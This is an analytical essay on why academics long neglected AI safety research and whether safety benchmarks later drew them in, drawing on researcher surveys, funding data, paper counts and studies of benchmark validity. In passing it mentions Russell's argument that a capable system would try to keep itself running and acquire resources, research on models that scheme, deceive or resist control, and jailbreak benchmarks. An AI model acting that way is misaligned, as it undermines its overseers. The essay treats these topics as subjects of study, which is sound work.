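Comparing versions of the same problem removes some of these difficulties. All work on resisting attacks had roughly the same industrial uses and the same distance from talk of superintelligence, yet most of it concerned one version. Hendrycks, Carlini and colleagues wrote in 2021 that research on adversarial robustness largely dealt with attackers who can make only small changes, as in the 8/255 task. Real attackers have no reason to obey that limit. Malware only has to get past the detector and doesn't need to look almost identical to a harmless program, and someone evading a copyright filter can rotate the picture.

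They encouraged researchers to study attacks that people can see and attacks that the defender doesn't know about in advance, and warned against focusing too heavily on any single simplification. Toner and Acharya similarly wondered whether the prestige of adversarial examples had led researchers to neglect related problems. The main cluster on adversarial examples contains 72% of the papers in their three robustness clusters.

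The preference for small changes has lasted. RobustBench was still the most widely used benchmark of its kind in July 2026, according to *VanillaBench* (2026). RobustBench's leaderboard includes only models built for robustness, so it doesn't show how much less accurate they are on unaltered pictures than the best ordinary models. *VanillaBench* adds that comparison.

The small-change version is also mathematically neat and takes few resources to study, so its popularity may not be due only to its metric. But its popularity is still better evidence for the effect of metrics than the comparison between problems, because so much else stays the same. It suggests that a metric has more influence on which version of a problem academics study than on whether they take up the problem at all. In 2022, Hendrycks and Woodside still considered adversarial robustness well known across machine learning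 and many other safety problems extremely neglected. Academics who already cared about robustness had gathered around its most convenient test, but most of the problems that worried people about highly capable AI had no such group of researchers for a test to attract.

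## What else kept academics away from AI safety?

A new benchmark can only attract researchers who already have some reason to care about the problem. Before 2021, many academics may have thought the danger from AI was too distant to work on, or may never have heard of it. Others may have been put off by the field's reputation, or lacked money or a suitable system to study. These explanations each lead to different predictions than the incentive explanation, and the evidence is strongest that most academics thought it was too early to work on AI safety.

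### Was the problem too far off?

If academics stayed away from AI safety because they doubted the work was worth doing, they would probably say so in a confidential survey. If publication incentives kept them away, many would probably say that the work was worth doing at the time.

*When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (Grace, Salvatier and colleagues, 2017) surveyed people who had published at NeurIPS or ICML in 2015. The survey went to 1,634 people, and 352 (21%) responded in May and June 2016. About 82% of the respondents worked in academia.

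Some of the questions were about an argument by Stuart Russell, who worries about machines that make very good decisions in pursuit of slightly wrong goals. If a system's objective depends on only some of the variables it controls, the system will often push the others to extreme values. For example, a system that has to maximise a factory's output has no reason to limit pollution unless its objective includes it. Russell adds that a capable system will try to keep itself running and acquire resources, because both help it complete its task.

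About 70% of respondents thought this was at least a moderately important problem. But 63% thought it was less valuable to work on in 2016 than other problems in the field, and only 8% thought it was more valuable. If the same people answered both questions, at least a third of them must have considered the problem important but less valuable to work on than others.

Academics more likely avoided AI safety because the problem seemed far away than because it seemed too hard. Taken together, the survey respondents gave a 50% chance that machines would outperform people at every task within 45 years, and 68% thought AI safety was no harder than other problems.

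AI Impacts, the research group where Grace works, repeated the questions in its *2022 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* and the *AI Impacts 2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI*.

| Share of respondents who thought that | 2016 | 2022 | 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Russell's problem was at least moderately important | 70% | 82% | 86% |
| It was more than moderately important | 39% | 58% | 54% |
| It was less valuable to work on now than other problems | 63% | 40% | 30% |
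| It was more valuable to work on now | 8% | 27% | 31% |
| It was harder than other problems | 33% | 57% | 57% |
| Society should give safety research more priority | 48% | 69% | 70% |

Between 2016 and 2022, the share of respondents who thought the problem at least moderately important rose by 12 points, while the share who thought it less valuable to work on fell by 23. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues, 2025), which compares the three survey rounds, reports that 167 people in 2016 and 263 in 2022 answered the question about society's priorities. If similar numbers answered the questions about Russell's argument, the 23-point fall is far too large to be due to chance.

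The forecasts changed much less. In 2016 respondents gave a 50% chance that machines would outperform people at everything by 2061, and in 2022 the date was 2059. Researchers had become more willing to start work on the problem without expecting such machines much sooner. They had also changed their minds before ChatGPT, which OpenAI released in November 2022, after the survey had closed in August.

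Much of the change may have come after 2019. *Forecasting AI Progress* (2022) reports a survey from late 2019 in which researchers were still very optimistic about the effects of human-level AI. The median respondent gave a 2% chance of an extremely bad outcome such as human extinction, compared with 5% in surveys from 2016 and 2022. The wording differed, so the figures aren't strictly comparable.

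AI Impacts describes the 2016 answers as "broad support" for the arguments of people who worry about AI safety. That fairly describes the answers about importance. But someone choosing a research project also has to think the work is worth doing now, and most respondents did not.

People who already cared about AI risk may have been more likely to answer. AI Impacts' *FAQ* accepts that this probably happens but argues that it has little effect. The invitations didn't mention risk, and in 2023 about 95% of those who answered one question reached the end. People who had thought little about the subject gave the same median chance of human extinction or a similar disaster as everyone else. These checks are reassuring about the median, but a few people who already cared about AI risk could have noticeably inflated a figure as small as 8%.

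If 8.4% of everyone contacted in 2016 thought the problem more valuable than other work, and 82% of those people were academics, then roughly 110 academics were keen on it. If nobody who ignored the survey agreed, there were about 24. McAleese's figures for 2020 include 39 academics, so there may not have been many other keen academics whom incentives could deter, at least among authors at these two conferences.

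Another 28% thought the problem was as valuable as other problems, which would be about 375 academics by the same method. If two problems seem equally valuable, an academic has good reason to choose the one easier to publish on. Incentives could therefore have deterred many more people in this group than among the enthusiasts.

### Academics who hadn't heard of it

In February and March 2022, Vael Gates interviewed 97 AI researchers, nearly all of whom had submitted papers to NeurIPS or ICML in 2021. About three-quarters had heard of AI safety, but only 41% had heard of AI alignment, the problem of making AI systems pursue the goals people intend. Thirty of the 97 accepted the basic argument for worrying about alignment once Gates explained it, but they had not heard of alignment before the interview, so they can't have been avoiding it because of reviewers.

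Fifty-five of the researchers also told Gates whether they would work on alignment, and 13 were potentially interested. Almost all of the 13 said they would need to learn more, or to have a more specific research question or some incentive. This somewhat supports the incentive explanation, because a good benchmark provides a specific question and makes results easier to publish.

The people who weren't interested said they had different research priorities or skills, wanted to see examples of the danger in existing systems, or felt too far from the leading edge to contribute. The published summary doesn't list difficulty publishing among their main reasons.

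Five or six months after the interviews, 51% of the researchers said the conversation had changed their beliefs in a lasting way, and 15% said they had done something new at work because of it. Gates could explain an argument but couldn't change how conferences review papers, so at least some academics responded to information alone. But the new actions may have been small, and people may exaggerate such effects when the interviewer asks.

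Gates was more likely to ask about working on alignment when the person seemed receptive, so 13 out of 55 probably overstates interest in the field. One person sorted most of the answers into categories, without a systematic check. The interviews also took place after 2021, when the subject was better known than before, so unfamiliarity was probably even more common in the years when academics were supposedly avoiding safety.

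### The subject's reputation

Academics who took the argument seriously might still have worried about what colleagues would think of them. For *Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence* (2016), Müller and Bostrom surveyed experts in 2012 and 2013, partly because some people were worried about high-level machine intelligence while others ignored the issue or considered it science fiction. The median expert gave an even chance of such machines by 2040–2050. *Forecasting Transformative AI* (2019) still described serious academic interest in forecasting human-level AI as recent.

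The reputation problem was worse for people who talked about existential risk. David Krueger told Transformer that, until recently, most academics dismissed them and their work on alignment as "very fringe". Naomi Saphra compared academics' suspicion to how people feel about someone trying to convert them to a religion. In 2022 Hendrycks and Woodside wrote that "safety" and "value alignment" were generally toxic words among machine learning researchers, and that many rolled their eyes at them.

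They gave two reasons for this. First, the field had made extravagant promises about human-level AI before, and lost funding and credibility when it didn't deliver. Researchers therefore disliked talk of very powerful AI, which made its risks hard to discuss. Second, safety researchers complained a lot but had produced little work that the rest of the field admired. If the second reason is right, part of the stigma was a judgment of the work published so far.

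Stigma should mostly affect work that is openly about AI risk, and similar research under a more respectable name should do well. The growth of research on robustness and interpretability fits this, and Hendrycks and Woodside noted that safety was becoming more acceptable by being associated with robustness and reliability. But stigma doesn't explain why so few academics worked on side effects, which they could study without mentioning superintelligence.

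The surveys suggest that many researchers privately took the subject more seriously than its reputation implied. Hendrycks and Woodside had no recent survey to draw on, so they relied mainly on Hendrycks's personal experience. Within a few months, 82% of respondents to AI Impacts' survey had called Russell's problem at least moderately important. An academic who expected colleagues to laugh may have been wrong about most of them, much as language researchers underestimated how many colleagues disliked the focus on benchmarks. But opinion varied with the question. In the same year, only 36% of the language researchers in Michael and colleagues' survey thought AI could plausibly cause a catastrophe this century as bad as nuclear war.

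People can also respect an argument without respecting those who make it. In 2023, Grace and colleagues asked to what extent people's concerns about future AI risks came from misunderstanding AI research, and 55% of respondents said almost entirely or to a large extent. In the same survey, 54% rated Russell's problem as more than moderately important. Grace and colleagues didn't specify whose concerns they meant, so respondents may have been thinking of the general public.

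Leading academics later made the subject more respectable. In May 2023, hundreds of researchers and executives signed a statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority. According to *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026), they included Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, both winners of the Turing Award, computing's highest prize. The statement came too late to affect who worked on safety before 2021. It also came after the large change in the surveys, so many researchers must already have changed their minds.

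### Who would pay for it?

Most academic research depends on government grants. Hendrycks and Woodside report that doctoral students usually work on whatever their adviser has a grant for. They add that even at top universities many professors have restrictive, high-pressure grants from DARPA. A student whose adviser has money for image recognition may therefore have little choice of subject. Awards from companies were another option for professors, but they were rare and usually worth only $50,000 to $100,000.

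Private donors began to offer significant sums for safety research in the mid-2010s. In 2015 the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit concerned with catastrophic risks, awarded about $7 million to 37 research teams, with most of the money coming from Elon Musk. In 2016 the grant-maker Open Philanthropy gave about $5.6 million over five years to help start Russell's centre at Berkeley.

Hendrycks and Woodside estimate that an American doctoral student costs about $100,000 a year and that a typical government grant in computer science is worth about $500,000. The average award from the Future of Life Institute was about $190,000, enough to pay for one student for almost two years. The Berkeley grant would pay for about 11 students a year. These grants could start a small field but not support hundreds of academics.

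If money was the main obstacle, academics should have applied for grants when they appeared, whether or not their problems had metrics. Nearly 300 teams applied for the Future of Life Institute's 37 awards, which is some of the best evidence that more academics would have worked on safety under better conditions. But the programme also covered law and economics, and some applicants probably wanted money for research they were already doing. The applications therefore don't show how much academics would have changed their work to get a grant.

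The funding explanation also has to account for robustness, which attracted thousands of papers with little help from donors worried about AI risk. Companies and defence agencies had practical reasons to pay for it, but before 2021 methods for supervising systems that did not yet exist had no obvious customer. American federal agencies still have limited interest in alignment research, according to Transformer, and much of the field therefore relies on donors. The largest donor, Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving), has provided more than $205 million since January 2024 to groups working on the effects of very powerful AI, about 16 times the combined value of the two early grants.

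### Nothing suitable to study

*Relative Principals, Pluralistic Alignment, and the Structural Value Alignment Problem* (2026) points out that discussions of alignment grew out of worries about hypothetical future systems. Some academics may have stayed away because the models they could use before 2020 were too weak to experiment on, and a metric wouldn't have changed that.

*On the Ethics of Building AI in a Responsible Manner* (2020) makes this argument unusually directly. It defines "strategic" misalignment and offers a proof that most machine learning algorithms then in use were not misaligned in this sense, but warns that careless use of existing technology could still produce the problem. The paper also argues that practitioners ignored alignment partly because the literature mixed up strategic misalignment with the accidents that are bound to happen in any complex system. If both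 count as misalignment, every technology is unsafe, and the theory doesn't tell engineers what to avoid.

If this explanation is right, academics should have studied the safety problems they could observe in existing systems and neglected the rest. Their work on adversarial examples and interpretability fits well, since any image classifier could be fooled and any neural network was hard to understand. Their neglect of supervision for highly capable systems also fits, because no such systems existed. Reward hacking doesn't fit, because it already occurred in small game-playing programs but few academics studied it. Some may have thought these faults were too different from dangerous ones to be worth studying.

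The surveys also fit this explanation. Researchers became much more willing to work on Russell's problem between 2016 and 2022, when language models improved dramatically, although their forecasts for human-level AI barely changed. Some of Gates's interviewees said in 2022 that they still needed to see the problem in current systems before they would work on it. But the subject's reputation and funding, among other things, also changed in those years, so we can't infer the cause from the timing.

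Some academics also thought it was too early to work on AI safety, and they may have been mostly right about new methods, though wrong about test datasets. Hendrycks and Woodside think datasets outlast techniques, which implies that little a safety researcher invented in the late 2000s would still have been useful in 2022, but a good dataset might have been. They add that early work could have produced professors who would later train students.

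### Safety researchers who kept to themselves

Some of the people most interested in safety didn't much want to take part in academic life. In a 2023 post, Krueger listed three reasons why safety researchers outside universities avoided machine learning conferences: they didn't need a wider audience, they didn't know how to write the papers, and they said they were too busy and nobody wanted to do it.

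None of the three reasons involves rejected papers, which suggests that many of these people never tried to publish and so weren't driven away by reviewers. But the field's conventions were partly why they didn't know how to write a paper. A researcher with a conceptual argument and no experiments would have had trouble fitting it into the format reviewers expected.

The separation probably discouraged academics too. A professor who wanted to learn about alignment had to read LessWrong, where, according to Transformer, careful technical discussions appeared alongside posts on transhumanism and "techno-eugenics". Krueger wrote there that some of the site's claims had led established academics to place its users at the peak of "mount stupid", the point where people know little and feel certain. The AI Alignment Forum was hard to join because newcomers had to earn existing members' trust, and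 working on alignment professionally was not enough.

A serious argument for keeping AI safety research outside academic publishing is that publishing rewards problems that researchers can finish and reviewers can check, so it may favour the easy parts of a hard problem. Robustness research, for example, has concentrated on tiny changes to photographs. Hendrycks and Woodside, who want more academics to work on safety, acknowledge a related danger that researchers who don't care about the original goal may gradually replace it with something less relevant.

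Working outside academia also had drawbacks. Hendrycks and Woodside think the safety community spent a very large share of its effort on reinforcement learning until shortly before 2022, while the rest of the field was making faster progress with other kinds of deep learning. Evidently, researchers could crowd into one area even without pressure from reviewers. More recently, language researchers have complained to the publication Transformer that newcomers to interpretability ignore academic work and rediscover existing methods.

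Some of today's reasons for avoiding academic publishing are too recent to explain why academics stayed away from AI safety before 2021. Marius Hobbhahn, who runs the safety organisation Apollo Research, says that even the fastest conferences take about three months, which feels like three years at the leading edge. That delay matters much more to someone who expects superhuman AI within a few years than it did to most researchers in 2016.

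Companies also offered an alternative to academia, which a young researcher who cared about safety and had the choice could easily prefer. In the early 2010s DeepMind gave safety researchers more resources and research time than universities could, and until about 2022 OpenAI let some of its staff do research with no commercial use. A doctoral student's stipend is now roughly a fifth of the median technical salary at OpenAI.

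But these departures can't explain why so few academics worked on AI safety. Even if all of the roughly 107 technical safety researchers in McAleese's figures for 2020 had worked at universities, the number of academics in the field would have less than tripled, and it would still have been tiny compared with the rest of machine learning.

### How the causes combined

These explanations don't compete in the sense that only one can be true. Suppose that an academic had to get past five obstacles to work on safety. Out of 1,000 academics, 40% had heard of the problem, and 40% of those thought it worth working on now. Half of the remaining people didn't mind the subject's reputation, half of those could find money and a suitable system, and half of those would accept the risk to their publication record. That leaves

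1,000 × 0.4 × 0.4 × 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.5 = 20 people.

The first two shares are close to figures from Gates's interviews and the 2016 survey, and the others are invented. If publication became as easy as on any other subject, the number of people would double from 20 to 40. If everyone had already heard of the problem and thought it worth working on, there would be 125 people, and easier publication would raise that to 250, adding 125 people instead of 20.

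The stigma around AI risk probably did more damage to papers without a metric. If a reviewer dislikes talk of AI risk but the paper reports better accuracy on a standard test, the other reviewers and the area chair can see the result. A paper about supervising future systems gives them much less evidence to judge, so a hostile reviewer can more easily persuade them that it is speculative. An author who expects this has a reason to leave out any mention of AI risk, or to choose another subject.

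People who think a problem is decades away also have little reason to build a metric for it. Building one is slow and uncertain, so an academic who accepted Russell's argument but thought it premature would sensibly leave the work to someone else. The best-known early tests, including Safety Gym and SafeLife, did come from outside universities. Independent researchers who published on forums might have been more willing to build tests, but they had less need for them because their readers would accept an argument without a score.

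Incentives may even have caused some of the disbelief. Hendrycks and Woodside argue that people who make AI more capable have a motive to think catastrophic risk isn't worth worrying about, because otherwise they would have to feel guilty or give up a lot to change subjects. Someone with a successful career in image recognition would find it comfortable to believe that safety is "important, but not yet." It's impossible to tell from the surveys how many of the 63% would have answered differently if safety research had been easier to publish.

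### If good benchmarks had existed

A good benchmark probably would not have changed the belief that it was too early to work on AI safety, because scores compare methods and don't show whether a problem is urgent. The SafeLife benchmark drew a weak response, as one would expect if most academics thought such problems could wait.

Unfamiliarity would have been easier to overcome with a benchmark. A popular benchmark makes its subject better known, and a student may use one before reading about why it was created. A benchmark might also have attracted some of the academics who rated Russell's problem as highly as others and had no strong preference. However, students would have found the benchmark through papers that used it, so somebody would have had to take an interest first.

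A benchmark would probably have helped most with stigma, because it lets people work on a problem without endorsing the views of those who worry about it most. It would have helped less with funding. Even if experiments on it cost little, a student whose adviser had a restrictive grant would still have had to work on the grant's subject.

Good benchmarks were hardly possible before 2020 for the problems that depended on more capable models. Researchers could have written a test of whether a model deceives its supervisor, but every model of the time would have scored very well because it wasn't able to deceive anyone. Nobody would have learned from those scores how to make a more capable model honest.

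## Did academics come once safety problems had benchmarks?

Between 2021 and 2026, academics gained new safety benchmarks, a respected place to publish them, chatbots good enough to experiment on, and more public money. Safety papers multiplied over the same years. Most of the growth came after ChatGPT's release rather than soon after the first push for benchmarks, but these changes came too close together to tell from the dates alone what caused it.

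### From a research agenda to prize money

In *Unsolved Problems in ML Safety* (2021), Hendrycks and colleagues told academics that four areas were "ready for research": robustness, monitoring, alignment, and external safety, which includes using machine learning to defend against cyberattacks. They asked for specific new tests, such as simulated worlds in which random shocks permanently change what happens next, and tests for dishonesty that check whether a model contradicts itself. They also wanted academics to start early because a safety method needs years of scrutiny, noting that a peer-reviewed proof of the four colour theorem stood for years before anyone found the flaw.

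The same year, NeurIPS opened a track for datasets and benchmarks, admitting in its announcement that there were "not enough incentives" for such work. In recent years the conference had accepted fewer than 5 papers a year that proposed new datasets, and only about 10 that systematically compared algorithms across many datasets. Its reviewing rules suited papers about algorithms. Reviewers often can't assess a dataset without learning who made it, and they also have to check how the data was collected.

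*Announcing the NeurIPS 2021 Datasets and Benchmarks Track Papers* (Vanschoren and Yeung, 2021) reports that the new track received 484 papers in its first year and accepted 174. Since 2022, the track's papers have appeared in the main proceedings, according to NeurIPS's *Datasets and Benchmarks*, so they look much like any other NeurIPS paper on a publication list. Some of the 174 would probably have appeared elsewhere, but the response still suggests that publication rules had been holding back benchmark work. The track covered all of machine learning, so we can infer little from these figures about how many people wanted to work on safety.

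The Center for AI Safety offered prize money for safety benchmarks. According to a reader's comment under Duan's *Race to the Top*, an early version of its SafeBench competition offered up to $500,000 for benchmark ideas. A later version, announced in the center's *$250K in Prizes*, ran from March 2024 to February 2025 with support from Schmidt Sciences, a philanthropic funder. It attracted nearly 100 submissions, and eight won prizes, according to the center's *AI Safety Newsletter #53*. The judges considered how clearly each benchmark assessed safety, how beneficial progress on it would be, and how easy it was to score. One of the three $50,000 first prizes went to Cybench, a test of AI agents' hacking skills, which a team of Stanford students and professors built, according to Stanford Law School's *Tool Co-Created by Stanford Law Student Wins AI Safety Prize*.

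Public money arrived in 2023 with the US National Science Foundation's $20 million Safe Learning-Enabled Systems programme, according to *A genealogy of AI safety*, a history of the field with data to June 2026. Hendrycks and Woodside estimate that a doctoral student costs $100,000 a year, so the programme would support 40 students for five years. The grants listed in the history total roughly $30 million a year in 2020 and 2021, $121 million a year in 2022 and 2023, and $134 million a year since then. But much of the new money funded government bodies, such as Britain's AI Security Institute, so academics received only part of it.

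### When the growth began

The most consistent data series on academic work is the language model's count of safety papers at NeurIPS, ICML and ICLR. The table shows this count alongside the number of safety preprints in *A genealogy of AI safety*, which counts each preprint once.

| Year | What changed | Safety papers at the three conferences | Share of accepted papers | Safety preprints |
|---|---|---|---|---|
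| 2021 | *Unsolved Problems*, NeurIPS benchmark track | 31 | 0.7% | 351 |
| 2022 | ChatGPT (November) | 48 | 1.0% | 427 |
| 2023 | National Science Foundation programme | 101 | 1.5% | 890 |
| 2024 | SafeBench opens | 370 | 4.2% | 2,191 |
| 2025 | SafeBench winners | 744 | 6.1% | 3,813 |
| 2026 | | 999 (without NeurIPS) | 8.3% | No full-year figure |

Growth was small in the year after *Unsolved Problems* and the first benchmark track. Preprints rose by 22%. Conference papers rose from 31 to 48, but with numbers this small the difference could be chance.

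Preprints then doubled in 2023, the first full year after ChatGPT. The largest jump at the conferences came a year later, which fits their deadlines. Papers for ICLR 2023 were due before ChatGPT came out, and papers for ICML 2023 were due less than two months afterwards. Authors at all three conferences had time to react before the 2024 deadlines.

ETO's much broader count also jumped especially sharply in 2023. ETO found about 45,000 safety articles from 2018 to 2023, and the yearly number rose by 312%, but safety's share of AI research stayed near 2%. Under the stricter definition used for the conferences, the share rose about 25-fold between 2019 and 2026, so growth was fastest in the kind of safety research that academics had previously done least.

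Young researchers became more interested too. ML Alignment & Theory Scholars (MATS), a programme that pairs people early in their careers with AI safety mentors, received about 20 times as many applications as three years earlier, according to Transformer. Some applicants presumably wanted jobs at companies rather than academic careers.

Most of the new papers came from outside the established safety community. In 2019, five of the nine safety papers at the conferences had a known connection to a safety organisation or funder. In 2026, only 150 of the 954 papers with readable full texts did. The search probably missed about a tenth of such connections, and some of the other papers came from companies, so the remaining 804 aren't all academic work. Even so, a few specialists writing faster can't easily account for the growth, because safety preprints increased ninefold between 2022 and 2025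 while the number of people at technical safety organisations only about doubled.

Duan had expected benchmarks to be especially useful in China. According to ETO, safety articles with Chinese authors rose by 365% between 2019 and 2024, compared with 66% for American authors. But articles with Indian authors rose by 1,481%, so AI research may have been growing faster outside the United States in general.

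### Causes that arrived together

A benchmark takes time to have an effect. Suppose a team read *Unsolved Problems* in late 2021, spent a year building a test and published it at the end of 2022. Other researchers would have used it in papers in 2023 and 2024, the same years in which ChatGPT would have had its effect. The slow growth of 2022 is therefore evidence against an immediate response to benchmarks, but not against a delayed one.

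Grants also take time to produce papers. A programme that opens in 2023 takes months to choose its winners, and their students need a year or more to publish, so the National Science Foundation's money can't explain why preprints doubled that year. It could have contributed to the growth in 2025. The timing of private funding doesn't fit well either. Open Philanthropy's yearly spending on technical safety peaked at $81.7 million in 2021 and was about $28 million in 2024, according to *A genealogy of AI safety*, while the number of preprints rose sixfold. Some of the people it supported in 2021 may have published later, but only 120 of the roughly 2,300 conference papers name it in their acknowledgements.

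The causes also affected one another. ChatGPT made AI a political issue, governments then paid for safety evaluations, and those evaluations became new benchmarks. ChatGPT's release also changed several things at once: students heard about the subject, companies needed models that would refuse harmful requests, and academics had a system worth testing. More precise dates wouldn't separate these effects.

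### What a fairer test would compare

ChatGPT and the new funding affected many safety topics at once, so comparing topics would remove some of their effect. Suppose one topic gets a benchmark in 2023 and a similar one doesn't. Papers on the benchmarked topic rise from 20 to 100 a year, and papers on the other from 20 to 80. If the topics are otherwise alike, the benchmarked one would have reached 80 papers a year anyway, so the benchmark raised the number by 25%.

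In a 2022 list, Hendrycks and Woodside gave their highest rating for neglect to both power-averseness (building systems that avoid gaining more power than they need) and the use of AI for research in moral philosophy. A handful of people were working on the first and nobody on the second. In 2023 researchers published MACHIAVELLI, a benchmark that measures power-seeking and other harmful behaviour in text-based adventure games. The two topics might be compared by counting how many papers followed on each.

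The pair isn't perfect, because Hendrycks and Woodside also thought power-averseness was easier to make progress on, which may be why somebody built a benchmark for it. Any such comparison has the same problem, since people tend to build benchmarks where they expect interest. A convincing study would need many pairs of topics in which both were growing at the same rate before one got a benchmark.

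By a rough comparison, interpretability research has evidently grown almost as fast as AI safety research as a whole, even though it still has no generally accepted metric. *A genealogy of AI safety* used a narrow keyword search and found that interpretability preprints rose from 69 in 2021 to 657 in 2025. That is almost a tenfold rise, compared with elevenfold for all safety preprints.

Researchers disagree about what made interpretability popular. Transformer quotes a paper by Naomi Saphra and Sarah Wiegreffe that offers some ordinary reasons: "Students need advisors. Funders need grant recipients. There is free pizza." Hendrycks blames the preferences of Anthropic's leaders and of grant-makers close to them. The history's records show only about $1 million in grants specifically for interpretability, but that total excludes Anthropic's own spending and general grants to groups that work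 on it.

The fastest growth was in reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), in which people's ratings of a model's answers guide its training. Preprints on RLHF and related methods rose from 25 to 1,777 over the same four years. RLHF has popular benchmarks, including public leaderboards that rank chatbots by people's preferences. But companies also use RLHF to train commercial chatbots, and that use would probably have attracted researchers without any leaderboard.

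### Do the safety scores measure safety?

The new papers help with safety only if the scores they improve are related to safety. *Safetywashing* (Ren, Basart and colleagues, 2024) tested whether safety scores mostly reflect a model's general ability. If they do, a company can raise them by training a larger model and then advertise the result as progress on safety, which Ren and colleagues call safetywashing.

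They started with 26 language models trained to chat or follow instructions, and 12 ordinary tests of knowledge and reasoning. They put the results in a table with a row for each model and a column for each test, and rescaled every column to have an average of 0 and a variance of 1. They then found the weighted combination of tests on which the models differed most, known as the first principal component. The capability score of model i is

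cᵢ = Σⱼ Bᵢⱼwⱼ,

where Bᵢⱼ is its rescaled result on test j and wⱼ is the weight of that test. This one number captured about 71% of the variation in the results.

Next they ranked the models by capability and by each safety benchmark, with higher scores always meaning safer, and calculated the Spearman correlation between the two rankings. When there are no ties, it is

ρ = 1 − 6Σdᵢ² / (m(m² − 1)),

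where m is the number of models and dᵢ is the difference between model i's two ranks. If five models come in the same order on both lists except that the top two swap places, Σdᵢ² is 2 and ρ is 1 − 12/120, or 90%. A value near zero means that the rankings are unrelated, and a negative one means that more capable models tend to score as less safe. Ren and colleagues treated anything below 40% as low. For comparison, the ordinary capability tests had an average correlation of 67.5% with one another.

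| Benchmark | What earns a high score | Correlation with capability |
|---|---|---|
| QuALITY | Answering questions about long texts | 88.8% |
| ETHICS | Recognising everyday moral norms | 82.2% |
| TruthfulQA | Avoiding popular falsehoods | 81.2% |
| Chatbot Arena | Giving answers that people prefer | 62.1% |
| Human-written jailbreaks | Resisting prompts designed to get past safeguards | −31.4% |
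| MACHIAVELLI | Behaving well in adventure games | −49.9% |
| Sycophancy | Not repeating the user's opinion | −66.8% |
| WMDP, biology section | Lacking knowledge useful for biological weapons | −87.5% |

Scores on around half of the safety benchmarks tested closely followed general capability. Small design differences could matter a great deal. Two common measures of whether a model's confidence matches its accuracy had correlations of 20.1% and 95.5% with accuracy itself, because the second also rewards the model for being right.

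Scores for robustness to adversarial examples, the subject that had attracted so many academics, didn't simply reflect better image recognition. Among 63 image classifiers trained to resist attacks, robustness to the standard 8/255 changes had a correlation of −41.8% with ordinary accuracy on ImageNet. The correlation was 97.9% for ImageNet-A, a collection of unaltered photographs that classifiers find difficult.

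The results are worst for supervision. Researchers who study how to supervise very capable systems often use QuALITY or GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions on which models' scores have a 77.7% correlation with their general capability. But these correlations are based on how many questions a model answers correctly on its own, whereas a supervision experiment measures whether people who don't know the answers can reach them with a model's help. A benchmark can therefore correlate strongly with capability and still be useful in such an experiment.

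Ren and colleagues respond that researchers tend to forget the rules for using a benchmark once it becomes popular. In research on corrupted photographs, for example, early papers corrected their scores for a model's general ability, but later papers gradually stopped doing so. Ren and colleagues also think researchers have a motive to describe capability work as safety work, since it may help them win grants.

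A property with a high correlation can still be important. If larger models really are more truthful, safety researchers can focus on faults that larger models won't fix, as Ren and colleagues recommend. Some of the correlations are also imprecise. With 26 models, a measured correlation of 62.1% is compatible with a true value from about 30% to 80%, and the range is wider if models from the same company resemble each other.

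Hendrycks, who had the idea for the study, had been arguing since 2022 for safety research that doesn't make models more capable, so the conclusion fit a view Hendrycks already held. But the study also criticises ETHICS and ImageNet-A, both of which Hendrycks helped create.

### What 210 safety benchmarks test

Yu, Engelmann and colleagues (2026) reviewed 210 benchmarks in *How should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?* They searched leading conferences and preprints for papers that combined the word "benchmark" with terms such as "safety", "fairness" or "privacy", then read and classified them by hand. New patterns stopped appearing after about 160, but they kept going to make sure. They examined how people design benchmarks, not how scores change with capability, though they cite Ren and colleagues' result as a further reason for doubt.

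They found that 170 of the benchmarks (81%) test only for known dangers with prepared triggers, such as a fixed list of prompts that have fooled chatbots before. Another 33 look for new examples of a danger that researchers already expect. Only two search for failures that nobody had predicted. One puts several AI agents together and watches for behaviour, such as herding, that wouldn't appear in a single agent. In addition, 68% of the benchmarks test single exchanges, although people usually have longer conversations with chatbots.

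Most of the benchmarks (79%) also rely mainly on the share of answers that pass or fail, which can be misleading. Suppose one model gives 20 bad answers in 1,000, all mildly rude, and another gives 10, including one set of working instructions for a weapon. The second model scores higher, 99.0% to 98.0%, but is far more dangerous. Only 36 of the benchmarks distinguish between levels of harm, and 14 of those give a principled reason for the levels they use.

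Yu and colleagues define AI safety very broadly, including bias and privacy, so these percentages may not hold for benchmarks of safety in the narrow sense. The sample also isn't random, because they stopped sampling when they no longer found anything new. Still, if even a small minority of benchmarks were open-ended, a sample would have to be very unusual to include only 2 out of 210.

The faults they describe are closely related to the features that make a benchmark popular. The Center for AI Safety had advised benchmark creators to produce a single number and to avoid scoring that needs human judgment, and a fixed set of prompts with pass-or-fail grading follows that advice. A search for unexpected failures produces no single number and needs human judgment to score. Two teams may also find different things, which makes it hard for reviewers to compare their results.

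### An ordinary project or an easier problem?

One view is that benchmarks turned safety from a career risk into an ordinary project. In the invented example of a doctoral student, a ready-made metric raised the chance of at least one accepted paper from 49% to 74%, even with sceptical reviewers. Students built Cybench, a safety benchmark, and won a prize for it. By 2026 about one in twelve accepted papers at ICLR and ICML was on safety, so choosing the subject no longer looked eccentric for a student.

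The less favourable view is that benchmarks drew academics to the measurable part of safety and left the rest as neglected as before. Of the 2,328 safety papers at the three conferences since 2019, 457 were about training models to behave as intended, 286 about attacking models to find their faults, and 199 about safeguards. Only 34 were about models that scheme or deceive. Nine were about control, which means preventing harm from a model that may be working against its operators. Five were about models that researchers train to have a dangerous trait in order to study it. These last three subjects together make up 2% of the total.

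They are also among the newest subjects, and much of the work on them appears in company reports and online posts that the count leaves out. Supervision is less neglected than before, at least by number of papers, since almost all the conference papers on it date from 2021 or later. But the number of papers may overstate this growth. Ren and colleagues complain that researchers increasingly use the subject's technical name, scalable oversight, for work that mainly makes models better at mathematics.

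Benchmarks diverted newcomers from neglected safety problems only if they would otherwise have worked on those problems. Someone who would have worked on image classification takes nothing away from them by choosing a safety benchmark instead. Only about 40 academics worked on safety in the narrow sense in 2020, so there were few people to divert at first. The risk is greater with students who are entering the field now out of concern about AI. They might be willing to work on supervision or deception, but they need to publish, and they can now do so on an easier safety problem.
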